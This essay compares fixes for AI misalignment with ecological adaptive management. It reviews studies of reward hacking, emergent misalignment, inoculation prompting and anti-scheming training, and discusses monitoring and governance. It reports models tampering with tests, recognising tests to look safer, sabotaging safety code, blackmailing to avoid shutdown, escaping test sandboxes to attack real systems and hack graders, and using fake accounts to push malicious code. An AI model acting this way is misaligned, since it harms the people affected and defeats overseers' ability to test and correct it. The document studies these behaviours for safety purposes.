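Researchers can easily misjudge how lasting such changes are. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could make models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles.

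In emergent misalignment, a fault that researchers trained into a model spreads in ways they didn't intend, so it isn't an example of a safety measure backfiring. The experiments involved no successful correction that let a problem build up, as successful firefighting lets fuel build up. If anything, they show why developers should keep bad examples out of their training data.

One result sounds like Holling's claim that a steady system becomes fragile. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with higher initial alignment scores dropped further when trained on insecure code, even after controlling for model size. But a higher initial score leaves more room to fall, and Schreiber and Goldstein warn that some models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. A proper test would give copies of one model different amounts of safety training, then train them all on the same insecure code.

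### When training rewards cheating

Reinforcement learning can teach a model bad behaviour without anyone choosing bad examples. If a grader checks only whether a model's program passes certain tests, the model can get full marks by tampering with the tests, which researchers call reward hacking.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from the company's training programme, choosing tasks that made cheating possible. The model learned to cheat and also misbehaved in other ways. It tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time when given safety research to work on.

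The team then tried to correct the model with standard safety training based on chat-like conversations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* reports that the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. Training on a wider range of situations worked better.

This is selective filtering, much like the suppression bias in firefighting. The correction removed misbehaviour from the situations it covered, so most of what remained was in situations it did not cover. The remaining misbehaviour was no worse than before, but it was harder to find by testing only conversations.

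Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study at the UK's AI Security Institute with four models whose weights are public. When the instructions described the cheats but asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most versions of the training. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. Among models that had learned about the cheats from documents, overall misalignment scores ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 per cent. In one test, one model framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials. But some of that model's misalignment may not have come from cheating, since a version trained the same way with the cheats disabled also became slightly more misaligned.

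A larger experiment followed in August 2026. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained one of Anthropic's large models on 80 tasks they knew it could cheat on. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model then broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

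Qi and colleagues' model appeared aligned wherever there was no obvious grader to satisfy, so ordinary tests of its behaviour were a misleading measure and gave little warning. But whereas fuel builds up because fires are suppressed, this model learned to cheat because its trainers deliberately left the cheating uncorrected. The experiment therefore supports Steinhardt's advice to grade strictly from the start.

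### Telling a model that cheating is allowed

In October 2025, two groups of researchers published a remedy that both called "inoculation prompting". They told a model to behave badly during training, then left out that instruction when they used the model. It behaved better than a model trained without the instruction.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally picks up both habits. If every training example begins with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answers in English, though still often in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training does less to change the model's general habits.

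The same trick worked on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this reduced misaligned answers from about 20 per cent to about 3 per cent in one smaller OpenAI model. A similarly worded instruction that mentioned no bad behaviour had no such effect, so the meaning of the words mattered.

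In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model entirely on solutions that cheated. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems honestly after training than before. Instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked.

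The method can be fragile. In one instruction, Wichers and colleagues told the model to behave as though the user's solution were right. Changing only "behave" to "respond" removed much of the instruction's effect. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that, in tests of emergent misalignment, the instructions often failed to bring out the bad behaviour at all, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests. These failures make it harder to choose a good instruction.

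MacDiarmid and colleagues had also tried inoculation, telling the model that cheating was acceptable. It then cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that Anthropic already uses the technique in training Claude.

Inoculation prompting resembles prescribed burning in that people deliberately allow something they would normally prevent. Both assume that prevention will sometimes fail. Some fires will start whatever crews do, and a grader with blind spots will reward some cheating. Trainers would have no reason to permit cheating if they could catch all of it.

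But inoculation and prescribed burning are alike mostly in how they are described. A prescribed burn uses up fuel, whereas a model trained with inoculation still learns to cheat. The training ties the wider misbehaviour to an instruction that users are unlikely to give. Inoculation is more like a firebreak, which leaves the fuel in place and works only if the fire doesn't cross it.

*Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes something closer to a dam's spillway. Developers would give a model a fairly harmless desire for reward before training. If flawed grading then encourages cheating, training should strengthen that desire rather than a more dangerous one, such as a desire for long-term power. This would also not use anything up, but experiments are needed to show whether it works.

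### Faults that return with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such remedies remove misalignment or only make it depend on the situation. They asked the usual questions, then repeated them with a cue that resembled the training data. In the experiments with insecure code and benign chat, for example, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as Python text.

| Training | Misaligned answers, no cue | With a cue |
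|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% benign chat | Under 0.4% | 25% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |

These remedies mostly removed misbehaviour in ordinary situations, and a developer who tested only those situations would have overestimated the remedies' effect. However, they often reduced misbehaviour when the cue was present too. Training on 10,000 benign examples removed almost all of it, although the remaining rate of 0.41 per cent could still matter in a product with millions of users.

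Inoculation also created cues that trigger misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained with the "malicious, evil assistant" line misbehaved when told to be honest or truth-seeking, though the same instructions did not make the original model misbehave. Because a cue can differ in meaning from the training instruction, it is hard to list all the cues in advance.

The effect was weaker when the model had generated its own training examples, as it does in reinforcement learning. In one test of GPT-4.1, 11.6 per cent of answers given with the original instruction were misaligned after such training, compared with 21.6 per cent when the examples came from another model. Harmless variations on the instruction produced no misaligned answers.

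### Has more correction ever made the fault worse?

Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues comes closest to a strict backfire. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, mixed with many ordinary answers. When a question used the same formatting as the Hitler examples, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

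Most of the inoculated models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when tested without that instruction, but did so almost every time with it. Even "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the rate to 90 per cent in some models, though others stayed at zero. So the correction greatly reduced the fault in the absence of particular instructions but made it much worse when they were present. A different inoculation instruction suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar wording brought the persona back.

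Adding benign examples to the insecure code lowered the overall rate of misbehaviour, even with the coding cue. But on a few questions, including one that offered the model a wish, adding more benign examples increased misbehaviour until it peaked at a middling mixture. The researchers trained six models at each of three key mixtures and found a clear difference, so it was not just chance.

Wichers and colleagues found a third case while trying to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers. Some of their instructions told the model to praise the user. Most of these either had no effect on how often it agreed with mistakes or made it agree more often. They did reduce praise, which was the behaviour they described but not the one the researchers wanted to correct.

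None of these results shows that stronger correction makes a fault worse overall. The first two depend on a cue, and the third came from a badly chosen instruction. The results are mainly a reason to test a correction on many kinds of question, because an average can hide a few answers that got worse.

### Training models not to scheme

Some faults are harder to measure because the model may be hiding them. OpenAI uses "scheming" to mean pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. In 2025 it worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, on training to prevent this. Bronson Schoen and colleagues report the full results in a paper, and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) summarises them.

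The researchers wrote a short set of principles, including a duty to report violations and a ban on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information. They trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read these principles and reason about them before acting. They then counted the models' covert actions in more than 180 test situations. The people who built these situations had not built the training tasks.

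Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini, though a few serious failures remained. On a separate set of conversations chosen to resemble ordinary use of ChatGPT, deception fell by more than half, from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI doesn't fully understand why this second improvement was smaller, and warns that it measured the two rates in different ways.

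The trained models also recognised tests more often, which complicates the result. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when the edits removed the idea that the situation was a test, and less common when the edits added it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20 per cent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 8 per cent. If training raises that share to 80 per cent, the measured rate falls to 2 per cent, although the model behaves no better in real situations.

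Recognition alone probably does not explain the whole improvement in o3, however. On the same assumptions, it could do so only if the trained model recognised at least about 97 per cent of the tests. OpenAI suggests only that recognition may explain some of the reduction. It also found that recognition increases during ordinary reinforcement learning unrelated to scheming, so giving up anti-scheming training would not solve the problem.

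Penalising the visible signs of misbehaviour can hide them without removing the cause. OpenAI tried to avoid this by teaching its models principles and by reading their reasoning without training it to look good. But written reasoning can also mislead. Golechha and colleagues saw models work towards an honest solution in their reasoning and then cheat in the answer. In their comparison, this happened more often when training included a strong penalty for drifting from the original model.

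Anti-scheming training is therefore the clearest case in which a measurement may be misleading. A low rate of covert actions can result from better behaviour or from better recognition of tests, just as the catch rates in the cod fishery could have two causes. There is no sign that the training led to worse scheming later, though a study that measured behaviour only in tests might miss it.

### Corrections that worked and lasted

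The best evidence against a general tendency to backfire comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from blackmailing people. In fictional scenarios, earlier Claude models had sometimes threatened an engineer with exposure of an affair to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe several ways of correcting this. They report an average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing people for crimes:

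| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples with fuller ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to improve the answers | 19% |

The result from the advice data is the most impressive, because the data was so unlike the tests. In the training data, a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, whereas in the tests the AI itself had to act. Yet the advice data worked about as well as the larger set of close imitations, with one twenty-eighth as much text. The tendency of training to affect behaviour in other situations, which causes emergent misalignment, helped the developers here.

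Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether a correction would last. They trained a smaller model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The improvement persisted and the model continued to get better, which is good evidence that the correction was not superficial. However, the reinforcement learning used tasks meant to encourage harmless behaviour, so it did not test whether good values survive training that rewards cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking.

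They trace the original blackmail to too little correction. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was conversations without tools, so it did not prepare the model to act as an agent. They think the model fell back on what it learned from its initial training data, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. Adding tools to the safety exercises helped, even though the tools were useless for the task.

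Training directly on imitations of the tests made test scores a less reliable measure of how a model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have achieved perfect scores on these tests. A perfect score is weak evidence that Haiku 4.5 behaves well elsewhere, because it was also trained on the imitations. It is stronger evidence for Opus 4.5, which was not.

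Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, suggest uneven progress in 2026. According to *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far by a significant margin. Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk, because a more capable model can do more harm in the rare cases when it misbehaves. *Reward Hacking*, another summary of the same card, describes ways of cheating that earlier models had not shown, such as repeating a measurement until a lucky result came up.

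Later models did not improve steadily. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, from June, describes its behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In July, the card for Opus 5 reported the best result up to then on the company's automated behaviour audit, while the card for Mythos 5.1 recorded a slight regression. These differences are small and do not look like signs of a system about to collapse, but they come from the developer's own tests.

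Those tests have missed serious problems. After Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic admitted in a September 2026 assessment that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. The assessment also found that biased reasoning had become less common in successive models, probably because of better training. Both findings are plausible, since training can reduce a fault without the company knowing how much remains.

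Researchers have also found other faults by testing models in new situations. A follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes agents in simulated workplaces that altered records, hid a change to some code or mislabelled a transcript. These faults may have been there all along, so finding them doesn't show that stopping the blackmail caused them. What we know about a model's faults depends on which situations people have tested.

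### Why Anthropic explains its rules

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. The document describes the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have, and the company uses it in training. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate "good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures", and tries to explain the rules it does set.

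Rules fail to anticipate every situation, and narrow training may affect a model's broader character. The constitution gives the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions. If Claude had to follow this rule even when doing so didn't help the person, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people.

Anthropic's worry that a model will draw the wrong general lesson from a narrow rule is consistent with the experiments on emergent misalignment, where the apparent motive for writing insecure code mattered more than the code itself. Holling and Meffe's objection to narrow targets is similar, but the mechanism is different, because they feared that managers would remove variation an ecosystem needed.

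The constitution still has some firm rules, including a ban on helping to make biological weapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder for a manipulative user to argue away. It uses them where a mistake would be so serious that these advantages outweigh the harm done when a rule occasionally doesn't suit the situation.

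*Teaching Claude Why* found that examples with fuller reasoning worked much better than examples of good behaviour alone, which supports explaining the reasons for good behaviour. The results are weaker evidence about firm rules, because Kutasov and colleagues did not compare a model trained on explained values with one trained on explained rules. No one has shown that a ban on helping with biological weapons makes a model behave worse in other ways.

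## Can AI development be managed adaptively?

AI companies can manage part of their work adaptively, because they can withdraw a faulty model, change a test or tighten a safeguard and then observe the results. But they seldom say in advance which results would make them change their plans, and outsiders see only some of the evidence. Trial and error also works poorly when nobody could recover from a mistake, so some decisions about AI need the kind of testing that biologists do before they release an insect.

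### Two proposals from complexity theory

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that regulators may have to act on AI before they have the good evidence they usually wait for. Damage to one system can spread to others, so waiting can multiply the harm from a failure, while the burdens of early safeguards are usually only additive.

Suppose a widely used trading program may have a fault that would do $1 million of damage in the first week, doubling every week after that. Safeguards would cost $5 million a week, and a study to find out whether the fault is real would take ten weeks. If it is real, waiting for the study without safeguards would cost $1,023 million. Ten weeks of safeguards would cost $50 million, so they are worth having if there is at least a 5 per cent chance that the fault is real. But if the damage stayed at $1 million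 a week, the safeguards would cost five times as much as they could save.

The argument therefore depends on whether the harm spreads, which regulators may not know at the start. Kolt and colleagues suggest judging this by how many other systems rely on the AI, which regulators can at least find out beforehand. They would have regulators tighten standards in response to interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, rather than wait for the final results. They also think AI may have to do much of the checking because human reviewers can't keep up. However, they warn that using models to check other models could create new feedback loops.

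Kolt and colleagues also want rules that change as information comes in, an idea they take from environmental management. Existing frameworks allow this. The European Union, for example, can amend its list of high-risk uses of AI, but it is unclear what information would lead it to do so. Kolt and colleagues think this vagueness may be an advantage, since nobody can write a rule for every contingency. In adaptive management it would be a serious fault, because a regulator with an open-ended standard can justify almost any decision afterwards. Duck hunters, by contrast, know beforehand which season a given count will lead to. A regulator could keep its discretion over the remedy and still announce which findings would trigger a review.

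A policy that is easy to change is not necessarily managed adaptively. A US president can revoke an executive order at any time, and President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI in January 2025. The revocation followed an election rather than a test of how the order had worked.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, wants governments to treat regulation as an intervention in a system that will react, not as a way to control it. Paz imagines a law that requires bias audits for AI that makes hiring decisions. A company responds by splitting the work among a program that filters applications, another that recommends candidates, and a person who signs off. Each part falls below the law's threshold, but the company goes on discriminating. Paz recommends that regulators simulate such reactions beforehand, measure who gets hired as well as whether each part complies, and include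 in the rule a way to withdraw it.

Measuring outcomes is the most useful of these changes, because a company can't pass such a test by redrawing the boundaries between its programs. The evidence for the proposal is thin, though. Paz says the pattern recurs, but the hiring case is invented. Simulations also include only the reactions that somebody thought of. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, by the same author, adds that researchers can experiment in universities because a failed trial there does limited damage, but that such experiments are still too risky in AI governance. That seems too sweeping, because a government could safely test a rule on hiring software in one region, even if it could not safely experiment with the most capable models.

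### Which mistakes are reversible?

Testers have already made and corrected some serious mistakes. In a test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left the internet connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI no longer connects models to the internet by default in these tests. The people affected had not agreed to take part, but the mistake did not prevent anyone from correcting it.

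Other steps are harder to reverse. A company can stop using a model that turns out to have a hidden fault, but if the model helped to design its successor, withdrawing it doesn't undo that work. This matters more as companies approach recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, because AI now does much of the work.

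### What monitoring has missed

In August 2026 Anthropic published a long report on the risks from its own models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reviewed the section on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

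That doubt is a serious problem for adaptive management. If a method would give a reassuring result whether the risk was low or high, managers can't use it to decide when to change course. The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied on Anthropic's account, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models shows that some faults can take months to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Kolt and colleagues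 expect this kind of automated oversight, and the review had the weakness they mention, because one Claude model was judging others.

The fourth incident took about seven months to find, and by then Anthropic had released newer models. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also reports that a gap in the company's screening for chemical and biological misuse went unnoticed for 11 months. It adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer measure improvement.

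### Better behaviour or better test-taking?

Developers can compare copies of a model in ways that no forester can compare forests, but they disagree about what the comparisons mean. Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models did better. According to XenoSpectrum, the possible reasons were better training and greater awareness of being tested. OpenAI's method of editing a model's reasoning, to add or remove the idea that it is in a test, could help separate the two.

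Company policies are harder to compare, because there is no second Anthropic to use as a control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR had to compare Anthropic with its own past, so other changes since then could have affected the result.

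Different laws in different places might offer better comparisons. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants any federal AI safety law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Researchers could then compare states with stricter and looser rules. Such comparisons would work better for hiring software than for the most capable models, which a company trains once and offers everywhere.

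### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (initial training on a large body of data) by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei called this wait an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that it could grow longer. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for a future law.

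The 14-day rule is clear about which models it covers and what Anthropic will not do with them. But the passage that introduces it contains no prediction of what staff will discover in those 14 days, and no result that would lead Anthropic to lengthen or drop the wait. The passage on the training delay likewise gives a purpose and a minimum length, but no measure of when alignment and security will be good enough. Both precautions may be sensible, but they are not yet experiments in Walters and Holling's sense.

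Anthropic could fix this fairly easily by listing the serious faults it has found in past models and how long after training it found each one. If it found most of them within two weeks, a 14-day wait would be about right. The break-in took seven months to find, which suggests that some faults take longer, though one case is weak evidence about the rest.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a numerical decision rule. The threshold is progress twice as fast as it was before AI helped with the research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed this early warning threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current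 ones.

The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, so nobody can say with confidence whether progress has doubled. A useful rule would specify how much uncertainty is acceptable and what to do when the range includes the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for automated research as a policy change. Revising a threshold can reflect learning, but outsiders then need to see the results under both the old and new definitions, as with the "healthy zone" for northern cod.

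Critics doubt that the measures would delay dangerous capabilities for long enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a forecasting group's estimate that the training delay would postpone them by a median of only two to three days. The mathematician Olle Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped during each delay, the delays would add only 84 days in total. Research won't stop, because staff can keep using the previous model.

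### When there may be no second attempt

The most serious objection to managing AI adaptively is that people can learn from an error only if they survive it. In the best-known version, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in 2022 that people must align a dangerously capable AI on the "first critical try", because a misaligned one would kill everyone and leave nobody to try again. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver can't see the edge, so slowing down is not enough and the only safe choice is to stop.

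A record without disasters offers limited reassurance. If each generation of models had a 39 per cent chance of causing a disaster, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of getting through six generations safely. Six safe generations therefore can't rule out a very high risk in the next one, even if the risk stays the same, which it may not. A misaligned system might also behave well until it could get away with behaving badly, in which case its good record would only show that it couldn't yet get away with it.

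People who favour continuing AI development reply that smaller models and staged releases allow mistakes that everyone survives. This argument has some merit, because the break-ins of 2026 revealed real faults while doing tolerable harm. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that one incident helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace. In it, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

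But lessons from weaker models may not hold for stronger ones. According to Ball, Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been premature, because studying the alignment of that year's models was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. If so, today's models may be just as poor a guide to those of 2029. Anthropic's risk report uses experience with earlier models as evidence that current ones are safe, but lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he thought most current models were well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

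Staged release, in which a company first offers a model to a few customers, can limit misuse and catch faults before they affect millions of people. But it doesn't restrict use inside the company, which begins before any customer sees the model and which the risk report treats as more likely to cause catastrophic harm than customers' use. The 14-day wait addresses this risk better because it restricts internal research.

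The objection shows that trial and error can't be the whole plan, but it doesn't settle whether companies should stop. Amodei argues that a pause is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, and wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, seek a deal with China, and resume slowly only if talks fail. They disagree mainly about how soon anyone will know how to align a superintelligent AI and whether China would agree to slow down. The ecological cases don't help answer either question.

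### Learning by doing or testing first

Some decisions about AI resemble setting a duck season, which managers can revise the next year, and others resemble releasing an insect, which they can't take back:

| Decision about AI | Can people undo it? | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a chatbot's instructions | Usually within days | Setting a duck season |
| Requiring companies to report incidents | Yes, by changing the rule | Setting a duck season |
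| Offering a model on the company's own servers | The release, but not every effect | A duck season, after testing |
| Using a new model to design its successor | Only partly | Releasing an insect |
| Publishing a model's weights | No | Releasing an insect |
| Running a model that could resist being shut down | Perhaps not | Releasing an insect |

The nearest equivalent to shutting an insect in with a single plant is to test what a model can do when people push it to cause harm, before studying how it normally behaves. If it can't do anything catastrophic even then, its aims matter less. METR's judgment that the risk was low depended mainly on evidence of this kind, which will stop being valid as models improve. Companies will then need good evidence about how models choose to behave, which is harder to get than evidence about an insect's diet because a model may recognise a test or hide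 what it can do.

Researchers who want to release an insect for biological control usually need a government's permission, whereas AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether their tests are good enough.

### Competition, secrecy and promises

Competition gives companies reasons not to learn, or not to act on what they learn. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits for better evidence may lose its lead to one that doesn't, much as a fishing crew that catches less cod may only leave more for other crews.

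Secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to learn. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that since October 2026 METR's researchers have had the same kind of access to Anthropic's systems as employees. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could also serve as instructions, but the redactions prevent other scientists from checking the most important evidence.

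Voluntary commitments are also easy to withdraw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that Anthropic's revised safety policy abandons its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Adaptive management also needs flexibility, but managers should use it to respond to evidence about the risk, not to keep up with a competitor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Even the training delay is hard to verify. One reader of StanislavKrym's (2026) post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs.

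Outside auditors could help with some of this. On December 3, 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by December 31, under voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone has settled what counts as adequate control. The auditors' usefulness will depend on whether they can publish findings a company dislikes and whether the company can replace them for doing so.
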